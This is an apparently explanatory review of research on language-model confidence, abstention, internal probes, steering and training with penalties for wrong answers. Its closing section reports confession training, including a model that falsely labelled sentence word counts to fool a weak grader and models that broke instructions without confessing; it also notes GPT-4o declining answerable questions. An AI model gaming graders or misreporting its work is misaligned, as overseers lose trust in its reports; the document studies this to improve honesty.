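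Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. All scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 to −3.86. The researchers then corrected the scale for five models by replacing each confidence level with a value learned from results on a separate set of questions. These models' SimpleQA scores rose to between 0.00 and 0.03.

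The correction greatly improved the scores, but a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones could do about as well. Llama 3.3 70B got 19% of the questions right. If it had reported 19% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.020, compared with 0.024 after the correction. Phi-4 would have scored 0.004 by the same method, matching its corrected score. On these obscure facts, the models' stated confidence seems to have contained almost no information about which answers were wrong, so the problem was much more than confidence that was too high overall.

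The score does not use the model's own choices, although its name suggests that it measures behaviour. It assumes a user who completely trusts the model's stated confidence. A model could score well and still answer every question whatever the penalty, so the score can identify poor self-assessment but not a failure to act on good self-assessment. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also points out that a single error made with near certainty can dominate the total. An error at 99.99% confidence subtracts 8.2 points, more than eight perfect answers can add.

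### What a confidence report measures

All these comparisons treat a stated percentage as a sign of what the model estimates internally, although training can shape it like any other text. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the model's belief converted into words or numbers, and lists several training methods that change the result, including rewards from people and imitation of a larger model. Yamin and colleagues warn that training a model on people's preferences could lead it to report systematically distorted probabilities. For instance, a model could learn to write "95%" if graders prefer answers that sound sure, or "60%" if they prefer modesty, without any change in how it chooses its answers.

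The wording of the request also affects a model's stated confidence. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for three possible answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer with a confidence level, its score on SimpleQA rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it was much less overconfident when asked for three answers, so neither report can be taken as simply what the model believed.

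*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) raises a more specific doubt, that stated confidence may predict a model's choice to answer or abstain better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions and stated their confidence without being told that a decision would follow. They then saw their answers again and chose whether to give them to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran and colleagues had already used confidence collected before the choice to model abstention, but the comparison with correctness was new.

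Stated confidence predicted whether a model would abstain better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 on the discrimination scale. This gap could appear even if stated confidence were an honest but noisy estimate of being right, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is below some cut-off will make choices that its confidence predicts very well. For the four models tested without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer options could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a typical discrimination of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Part of stated confidence thus seems to express how ready the model is to stand by its answer, separately from the evidence for it.

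The result weakens one of Barkan and colleagues' arguments. They take the close agreement between estimates and decisions as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But if both come from the same readiness to go ahead, they would agree even when the estimate was a poor guide to the chance of success. The agreement would show that the model was consistent, but we would need the actual results to know whether it had assessed itself well.

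Wang and colleagues' argument has the opposite weakness, because when a model's choice contradicts its stated confidence, the choice may be the better of the two. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 81% but was right about 97% of the time. At penalties of 10 and above, only 2% of its decisions agreed with its stated confidence, which makes it look irrational. But it would have scored slightly lower if it had followed its stated confidence, because it would have withheld many correct answers. The model may have had a better estimate than the one it stated, or its tendency to answer may have suited an easy test.

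## Confidence signals inside the model and what they control

A model's stated confidence and its choices are both outputs, and training can shape either. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change those numbers to see how that affects the answer.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each list. A probe takes one of these lists and estimates the probability that the model's answer is right.

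Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, followed a typical recipe. They put factual and mathematical questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the hidden states at the last token of the question. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight:

estimated probability of being right = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b).

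Here the h's are the activations, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers find the weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones on some of the questions, then measure discrimination on the rest. The language model does not change. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it raises the probe's estimate.

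The researchers used the answer key to find the probe's weights, and the model itself need not combine its activations in the same way. A successful probe therefore shows that the model contains the relevant information, which is one of the five conditions for an honest admission, but not that the model can access it, which is another.

### From P(IK) to Gnosis

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to predict, from a question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from a 52-billion-parameter model and used the share of correct answers as the training target. Discrimination was 0.86 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.69 on Python programming and 0.62 on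 school mathematics problems.

Kadavath and colleagues retrained the whole model along with the added output, rather than probing a fixed model. Their result shows that a model can learn to predict its own successes, but not how much of the information it had before retraining. They also noted that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

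In 2024, Orgad and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activity. According to Ashuach and colleagues' summary, Orgad's team found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in particular tokens, and that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. But *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that such probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, and fail on very different ones. A model may therefore have several separate signals of error instead of one general signal.

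Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built a more elaborate reader called Gnosis. It uses the final layer's hidden states across the whole prompt and reply, along with the model's attention maps, which record how strongly each token draws on the others. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters and reads models with 1.7 to 20 billion, which stay fixed. On the smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had a discrimination of 0.95 on competition mathematics, 0.87 on TriviaQA and 0.80 on academic questions, compared with 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 for a simpler probe that read a single token.

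The model's words and choices do not depend on Gnosis's output, although Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a self-awareness mechanism. The signal is also not private to the model that wrote the answer. A version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.86 when judging TriviaQA answers from a larger model in the same family, compared with 0.89 for a version trained on that larger model.

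### The model's own errors or hard questions

A probe that predicts a model's errors by recognising hard questions has not found self-knowledge. To test for this, Ashuach and colleagues trained probes on one model's activity to predict a second model's errors. On the full sets of questions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on the second model's own activity. But two models were usually both right or both wrong (on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones), so a signal that predicts Gemma's errors also predicts Llama's fairly well.

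The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now had an advantage of about 5% in all nine combinations of model and question set, but on mathematics it had none. So a small part of the signal seems to come from the model's own memory, at least in models of this size.

Comparing two answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) ruled out prompt length as the explanation in one small model. A probe had a discrimination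 of 0.84 when predicting, before the model wrote any code, whether that code would work, compared with 0.66 for prompt length.

Some errors may leave no sign in a model's internal states. Ashuach and colleagues cite work by Chi and colleagues in which the internal states behind hallucinations caused by retrieving a wrong fact were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers. That would be a case of a model not knowing its limits.

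### Testing whether the model uses the signal

Researchers test whether a model uses a signal by changing it. In activation steering, they add a chosen direction *v* to the hidden state while the model is running:

new hidden state = old hidden state + *c* × *v*,

where *c* sets the strength, and a negative *c* pushes the opposite way.

A probe can read information from a model even when steering with that information fails to change the model's behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reviews several examples of this gap and describes AI agents that failed to act even though a probe could read their activity with a discrimination of 0.99. When steering fails, the model may still be using the information in a way too complicated to imitate by adding a fixed direction.

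Whether a signal has any influence can also depend on the prompt. In *TRAPSBench*, Qwen3-VL-8B encoded the difference between videos with and without the evidence needed to answer. Steering the model towards "evidence missing" raised abstention on the comparison questions from 11% to 54% under a prompt that gave it guidance, but only from 0% to 1% under the standard prompt. This fits Elga and Rayo's idea that information can be available for one purpose and not for another.

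### Confidence and free abstention

Kumaran and colleagues ran a four-phase experiment that combined measurement with steering. In phase 1, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option and calibrated these probabilities using 1,000 other questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because the models had not yet been offered that choice.

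In phase 2, the same questions came with a fifth option for abstaining. According to the prompt, some questions might have no correct answer, and it was better to be safe than sorry. In fact, every question had a correct answer. The table compares the two phases. Its last two columns are calculated from the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined, in the same way as for Hampton's monkeys.

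| Model | Discrimination of option probability | Abstained in phase 2 | Confidence at which abstaining was a toss-up | Accuracy on answered questions | Implied accuracy on declined questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 57% | 77% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 27% | 38% | 57% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 82% | 74% | 77% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 44% | 68% | 71% | 59% |

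The toss-up points come from fitting a curve to each model's decisions. GPT-4o behaved as if it had a confidence threshold of about 77%, though nobody had given it one. Its shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. On the fitted curve, it abstains about 73% of the time at 57% confidence and still about 27% of the time at 97%. The exact threshold is uncertain. The 77% figure comes from a curve that also accounts for question difficulty, while the published coefficients for a curve based on confidence alone put the toss-up point at about 56%.

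Confidence was the best predictor of whether GPT-4o abstained. Its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, the amount of relevant text a Wikipedia search found, or any measured feature of the question's wording. This is good evidence that abstention followed something closely related to confidence.

This result is much weaker evidence that GPT-4o knew which answers were wrong. It would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, compared with 69% of those it answered. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 0.3, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-5-mini's choices on the original, open-ended SimpleQA questions. Some of the difference arises because GPT-4o's questions were multiple choice, and a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

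Kumaran and colleagues report a correlation of −0.97 between GPT-4o's confidence and its error rate. This can coexist with such a low sensitivity because the correlation compares averages for 14 groups of answers, and averaging hides how much the confidence levels of right and wrong answers overlap. Stated confidence was even less informative, with a discrimination between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four models. But it helped predict when each model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the option probabilities.

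### Steering Gemma between 66.5% and 7.0%

Phase 3 tested cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers took questions that Gemma had answered correctly in the phase 2 format and selected 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to the abstention option and 25 on which it barely did. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as the steering direction and applied it on 500 other questions.

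Gemma abstained on 28% of these questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. Changing the internal activity therefore changed the decision, a causal effect that a correlation between confidence and abstention could not have established.

Steering hardly affected how well Gemma chose which questions to answer. As coverage rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering left the answers unchanged, the extra answers were right about 51% of the time. In signal detection terms, steering strongly shifted Gemma's criterion, but Gemma had little sensitivity.

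They then asked how steering produced its effect, using a mediation analysis. Suppose a training course raises salaries, and we want to know whether it does so by improving skills or by expanding contacts. For each route, we multiply the course's effect on the intermediate step by that step's effect on salary. Kumaran and colleagues considered two routes from steering to abstention:

- Steering could shift probability from the abstention option to the real answers. This route accounted for 67% of the total effect.
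- Steering could change the rule that links confidence to abstention, so that Gemma became more or less willing to answer at the same confidence. This route accounted for 26%.

A direct effect outside both routes was 39% the size of the total effect, which brings the sum of the percentages to about 132%. The sum can exceed 100% because the analysis uses a nonlinear relationship between its measures and the probability of abstaining.

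The 67% is also less informative than it looks. Gemma always gave its most probable reply, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option was more probable than every real answer. The first route measures the change in the gap between those probabilities. Finding that steering affected abstention largely through this gap is therefore close to finding that it affected abstention by making abstention more probable. It does not show that Gemma first estimated its chance of being right.

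The steering direction has a similar problem. The researchers built it from questions that already included the abstention option, and selected those questions by how strongly Gemma preferred to answer. The direction may therefore represent "answer rather than abstain" more than "this is probably right". Kumaran and colleagues argue that a direction should come from the context where it will be used, which is common practice but does not remove the ambiguity.

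In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) derived separate directions for three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional that the model could not know, and a harmful request. In Qwen3-4B, steering along the direction for one reason also changed abstention for the others, while random directions had no effect. A direction can therefore control abstention partly because it carries a general tendency to decline.

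### Following an instructed threshold

In phase 4, the models were prompted to rate their confidence privately from 0 to 100 and to answer only if it exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, and phase 1 confidence still helped predict which questions they declined.

For each model, the researchers estimated the threshold at which answering and abstaining were equally likely:

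toss-up threshold = weight × confidence + shift.

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a weight of 1 and a shift of 0. If it were 80% confident, it would answer at every threshold below 80% and abstain at every threshold above it. The last column below, calculated from the published curves, shows how gradual the actual switch from answering to abstaining was.

| Model | Weight on confidence | Toss-up threshold at 80% confidence | Rise in threshold needed to take abstention from 20% to 80% |
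|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect compliance | 1.00 | 80% | 0 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% | 86 points |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% | 81 points |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% | 109 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% | 46 points |

DeepSeek's weight is nearly ideal, but its decisions changed so gradually that, at a fixed confidence, raising the threshold across its full range would not move its abstention rate from 20% to 80%. GPT-4o was too cautious. Its shift of −97.6 implies that it would usually decline to answer when its confidence was below 54%, even at a threshold of 0, where it should answer everything. Its accuracy on answered questions rose by only about 1 percentage point for every 10-point rise in the threshold.

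Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold changed the models' decision rule and left their confidence fundamentally unchanged. The claim about the decision rule is well supported. The claim about confidence is harder to establish, because they measured confidence in phase 1, before giving the models any threshold. That measure could predict abstention at every threshold even if the threshold instruction also changed the models' confidence.

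### How widely the finding applies

Confidence predicted abstention in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analyzed. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on just 4% of questions in phase 2, which left few abstentions for confidence to predict. Failures in models that almost never abstain most need explaining, but this experiment does not show whether Llama lacked a usable confidence signal or had one and did not act on it.

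Gemma's phase 4 results also depend on the specially chosen prompt described earlier. Only Gemma was steered. The prompts told all the models to reply with a single number, so the findings may not apply to models that reason before answering.

These conditions may help explain why Wang and colleagues found that abstention barely changed with the penalty. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models the threshold and told them to compare their confidence with it, while Wang and colleagues left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty.

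### Readiness to answer and being right

In a later study of Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran avoided the main problem with the earlier steering direction. He recorded the model's activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining, and built a direction from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence. He then removed the part it shared with a similar direction for the option probabilities. Steering with the remainder towards low confidence still clearly raised later abstention, while steering towards high confidence lowered it only slightly, perhaps because Gemma 4 seldom abstained anyway. The test covered only 200 questions and one model, but it is better evidence than the earlier steering that something expressed in confidence reports also affects choices.

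Kumaran also trained two probes on the activity recorded just after the answer. One predicted whether Gemma 4 would later abstain, with a discrimination of 0.94. The other predicted whether the answer was right, with a discrimination of only 0.66. The probes' directions were nearly at a right angle, so activity could change a great deal along one while barely changing along the other.

The answers fell into two distinct groups along the direction for abstention. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which Gemma 4 later abstained. The decision was therefore largely settled before the model received the option to abstain. Activity at the end of the question predicted abstention with a discrimination of just 0.68, so most of this signal appeared only after the model had answered.

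Gemma 4 thus has access to an internal signal that affects its choices, but the signal mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by an answer. The signal still seems to be related to whether the answer is right, since models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every combination of model and question set that Kumaran tested. For the models that answered without reasoning, the difference ranged from 3 to 22 percentage points. At the low end of that range, a model could base its abstentions entirely on its confidence and still withhold right answers almost as often as wrong ones.

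A larger penalty could make such a model decline more questions, but would not make it better at choosing which ones to decline. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that control caution and style without tying them closely to correctness, though his experiments did not test how the signal arose.

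## Changing the rewards in training

Kumaran suggests that current training rewards caution and style more than correctness. Researchers can test this by changing the reward. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on graded answers, they can deduct points for wrong answers. Unlike points offered in a prompt, these change the model's weights.

Penalizing wrong answers during training removes the need for most of the assumptions that make a failed prompt experiment hard to interpret. The model doesn't have to understand the scoring rule, aim for a high score, or work out that a penalty of 9 means it should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. Suppose it occasionally declines to give a little-known chemist's birthday. Declining scores 0 and its guesses usually lose points, so training makes it decline more often. Training can therefore weaken a habit of answering even when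 instructions hardly affect it.

If a model still can't pick out its weak answers after such training, that is better evidence than a failed prompt that it has no usable sign of its errors, although training can also fail for technical reasons. Success is harder to interpret after training than after a prompt.

### Revealing knowledge or teaching it

During training, a model may have thousands of its answers graded. If it then declines to give the chemist's birthday, it may always have had a sign that the date was doubtful, and training taught it to use that sign when replying. It may instead have learned that dates for obscure people tend to lose points. The same doubt applied to Hampton's monkeys, which also had thousands of trials to learn from.

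A model might get 95% of questions about country capitals right and 10% of questions about birthdays. If after training it answers every question about capitals and declines every question about birthdays, it will make far fewer errors, but it may be unable to tell which birthdays it knows.

Researchers have three checks that help:

- They can use little training data. A few hundred graded answers leave less room to learn which subjects are hard, so a large improvement suggests that the information was already there. But pretraining also teaches a model which facts are obscure, and a few examples may be enough to make it act on that.
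- They can test the model on new subjects. A model that trains on mathematics and then gets better at spotting its errors about history has learned more than which mathematics problems are hard. It might still have learned to distrust anything unusual.
- They can train a second copy on the same questions, but with labels that show which ones a different model gets right. If both copies choose equally well, the training probably taught general difficulty. If the model's own labels work better, it has some information specific to itself, though the labels may have supplied part of it.

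The last check needs many questions because the two models' labels would mostly agree. Ashuach and colleagues found that two models are usually right and wrong on the same questions.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They first included a randomly chosen threshold *t* in each prompt and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The model became more cautious, but it declined to answer about as often at every threshold, which was too often when wrong answers carried no penalty.

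They then took the decision away from the model. It gave an answer and a stated confidence *p*, and an outside rule withheld the answer if *p* was below *t*. To reward the confidence, they averaged the score over every threshold from 0 to 1, after rescaling it so that a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 1 and an abstention earned 2*t* − 1. This gives

reward for a right answer = 2*p* − *p*², and reward for a wrong answer = −*p*².

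At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. If the model states confidence *p* and its true chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence accurately. Its average reward is then *q*², so it also gains by getting more answers right.

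The table compares the original model with two trained versions, one rewarded only for right answers and one trained with the confidence reward. AIME is a mathematics competition, and BeyondAIME is a set of 100 harder problems. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Test and measure | Original | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for confidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 59% | 71% | 76% |
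| AIME 2024, discrimination | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| AIME 2024, calibration error | 33 | 22 | 3 |
| BeyondAIME, accuracy | 29% | 36% | 40% |
| BeyondAIME, discrimination | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| BeyondAIME, calibration error | 63 | 56 | 18 |

On AIME 2024, the version without a confidence reward already ranked its right answers well above its wrong ones by confidence. The model therefore had much of the information before it was rewarded for reporting it, and the clearest effect of the new reward was to bring its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy. The ranking improved more on BeyondAIME, to well above GPT-5's score of 0.71, although GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems.

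Wu, Liu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, whose obscure factual questions have little in common with the mathematics it had trained on. Discrimination rose from 0.56 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at about 6%. They conclude that a model can learn calibration as a skill independent of factual knowledge. The improved discrimination suggests that something carried over from mathematics to facts, but calibration was still poor, with an error of 46 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 52%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about the same calibration error but got 55% of the questions right.

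Because the improvement transferred to such different questions, the model is unlikely to have only memorised which mathematics problems are hard. But it may have learned to lower its confidence whenever a question looked obscure. The SimpleQA comparison also omits the version rewarded only for right answers, so some of the improvement could come from mathematical training in general.

In another version, the model gave a confidence level for each step of its solution, although the reward still depended only on the final answer. The lowest level counted as its confidence in the whole solution, so it did best by giving low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. On BeyondAIME, discrimination between right and wrong steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Individual steps were not graded, so the model could not have learned directly which ones were wrong. But a failed solution often contains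 several wrong steps, so recognising failed solutions would account for part of the improvement.

### One model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues let the model decide whether to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost L points. They did a separate training run for each value of L. The table shows results for three versions of Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The scores are per 100 questions and are calculated from the shares in the other columns.

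| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers removed about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. With a penalty of 10, the model gave up many more right answers. If it could have answered as accurately as the version trained without a penalty, about 75% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Withholding them was still sensible, because at this penalty answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 91%. In the earlier prompt experiment, stated penalties of up to 100 had hardly affected larger models. Together, these results fit Mohamadi and colleagues' view that the obstacle is an ingrained habit.

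They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. With a penalty of 1, the model declined about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a puzzle's complexity is visible in its text, like the public cues in the monkey experiments, and 80,000 examples are enough for the model to learn which puzzles are hard.

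The researchers got a more informative result by repeating the same prompt each time this model declined a puzzle, up to a total of 64 attempts. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. The model therefore solved about 79% of the puzzles it first declined and later answered. The text of a puzzle doesn't change between attempts, so its visible difficulty cannot explain why the model first declined it and then solved it.

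Random changes of mind are also a poor explanation. The version without a penalty got 84% of all puzzles right, which implies it would have solved only about a third of those the cautious model first declined. If the cautious model had chosen at random when to answer those puzzles, its later answers should have been about that accurate, but they were more accurate. It seems to have declined when an attempt was going badly and answered when one went well. This inference assumes the two versions were equally good at solving puzzles, which the experiment did not establish.

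A penalty can also be too large for training to work. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle. The algorithm compares the rewards of several replies to the same puzzle. If the model abstains in all of them, they all earn 0, and training no longer pushes it toward answering. Moon cites *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) for this kind of collapse. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but only 10% later. A model that ends up declining everything may therefore have had useful information that training did not bring out.

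Training a single model to adjust to different penalties was less successful. Mohamadi and colleagues stated a penalty between 0 and 10 in each MATH prompt and used it in the reward. Abstention rose by only 8 points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for models that each trained on one penalty. A model trained on a constant penalty of 3.6, the average, did slightly better. Training changed the model's general caution much more than its response to the stated penalty.

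### Training the model or training a judge

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found the same weakness in Qwen3-14B and offer a partial explanation. For a confidence threshold *t*, they rewarded a right answer with 1 − *t*, a wrong answer with −*t* and an abstention with 0. The expected reward for answering is therefore *p* − *t*, where *p* is the probability that the answer is right. They trained the model on 504 TriviaQA questions at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%. As a control, they trained another version on the same prompts but always set *t* to 75% when calculating its reward.

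Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points in the first version and 2.2 in the control. The small drop therefore did not depend on a reward that changed with the threshold.

The reason may be how the reward is calculated. At a threshold of 60%, right and wrong answers earn 0.4 and −0.6. At 90%, they earn 0.1 and −0.9. The difference is 1 in both cases. Because the algorithm compares each reply with the others to the same question, the threshold matters only when some of those replies are abstentions. A model that nearly always answers therefore learns almost nothing about the stakes.

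Terven and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model, the judge, to predict whether an answer is right, and left the answering model unchanged. They trained the judge on 8,000 answers to 2,000 questions. The system showed an answer only if the judge's probability, after rescaling, exceeded the threshold. The table compares four methods, with results averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. Scores are per 100 questions, and NQ-Open is a different set of factual questions.

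| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Errors among answers | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −14.1 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.9 |
| Trained to answer or abstain | 0.9 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.3 |
| Rescaled P(true) | 2.4 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.1 |
| Trained judge | 4.2 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.2 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more selective than the prompt alone did. But the researchers could not show that any of their four training recipes was better than another, because the differences between them varied from one training run to the next.

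The judge did best, and a better scale was not the whole reason. The researchers gained nothing when they used the same 8,000 labels only to rescale P(true). The judge's discrimination was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.79 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for P(true). Its ranking was still better on the new questions in NQ-Open, but its scale no longer fit them, and all four methods scored worse there than a model that declined every question.

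No judge was trained on another model's answers for comparison, so we can't tell whether this one detected signs of error specific to Qwen or learned what unreliable trivia answers look like in general. The grading was also crude because it accepted only exact matches with a list of answers. A review of 150 selected replies found 40 right answers marked wrong, so training probably punished some right answers.

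### When a stricter threshold brought more answers

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* did include the comparison with another model's labels. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, using example replies instead of rewards. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, the example reply was an answer if the model's rescaled P(true) exceeded the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. A later version used four thresholds. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each version answered. An asterisk marks the thresholds that appeared in that version's training.

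| Stated threshold | Trained at two thresholds | Trained at four thresholds | Rescaled P(true) above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 64* | 68 |
| 50% | 31* | 27* | 36 |
| 60% | 4 | 19 | 27 |
| 75% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 0* | 0* | 1 |

The first version answered 31% of the questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. One likely reason is that only 3.3% of the training examples at 90% were answers, so the model mostly saw one threshold that meant "sometimes answer" and another that meant "decline". A version trained with four thresholds answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds not used in training. But it was also trained on 50% more examples, and Moon ran it only once.

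Neither version stayed cautious when the wording of the prompt changed. With the threshold at 75%, Moon added a line asking the model to keep its reply to a few words. The first version then answered 93% to 94% of the questions, up from 1%, and the second answered 93%. The original model had reacted similarly to the line, going from 38% to 97%, so training had not removed this reaction. When the prompt stated penalties of 1, 3 or 4 points instead of a threshold, the first version answered 32% to 42% of the questions and did not become more cautious as the penalty grew.

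Moon then trained a copy of OLMo 3 on labels from Qwen2.5-7B. This copy was as good at choosing which questions to answer as the copy trained on OLMo 3's own labels. A policy of answering the questions that other models tended to get right did equally well. Moon therefore calls what the model learned a sense of general difficulty rather than self-knowledge.

OLMo 3 had better information than it used. When 200 labelled questions were used to rescale P(true), an outside rule with a 75% threshold scored 2.3 points per 100 questions. It scored 3.6 with all 2,540 labelled questions and −4.2 with 100. Rescaling does not change how P(true) ranks answers, so P(true) must already have separated many of the right answers from the wrong ones. However, P(true) judges a finished answer, and the trained model had to decide before it wrote one. Its choices scored only 0.3 to 2.2 points per 100 questions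 less than a rule based on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer. Kumaran likewise found that most of the signal behind Gemma 4's abstentions appeared only after it had answered. Some of the information that training was supposed to bring out may therefore not have existed when the model had to choose.

The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 75%, its score rose from −5.4 to 8.8 points per 100 questions, and its own labels led to better choices than OLMo 3's labels did. This suggests some information specific to the model, although it comes from one run and 500 questions.

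Moon also tried to train stated confidence directly. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 ended up reporting 29% for almost every answer, much like Model A with its constant 50%. Yet before the training, the model's P(true) had a discrimination of 0.81, so the model had information that separated its good answers from its bad ones. A failed attempt to train self-assessment is therefore not enough to show that a model lacks this information.

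### Rewarding a model for confessing

A habit of answering or a faulty decision rule can explain all these failures without deliberate misreporting. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method meant to remove a model's incentive to report falsely.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when asked. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get another for admitting it.

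OpenAI tested the model in situations designed to provoke cheating, scheming, hallucination and disobedience. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of its faults that it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it misbehaved in half.

In one experiment, a model disclosed information in its confession that it left out of its answer. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whether or not the counts were right, for example putting "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. It had noted in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure. The grader was a weaker model that counted badly, and the false labels fooled the grader more often as training continued.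 Yet the confessions, which the same weak model graded, became more accurate, until the model being trained admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the task. In the confession, a denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

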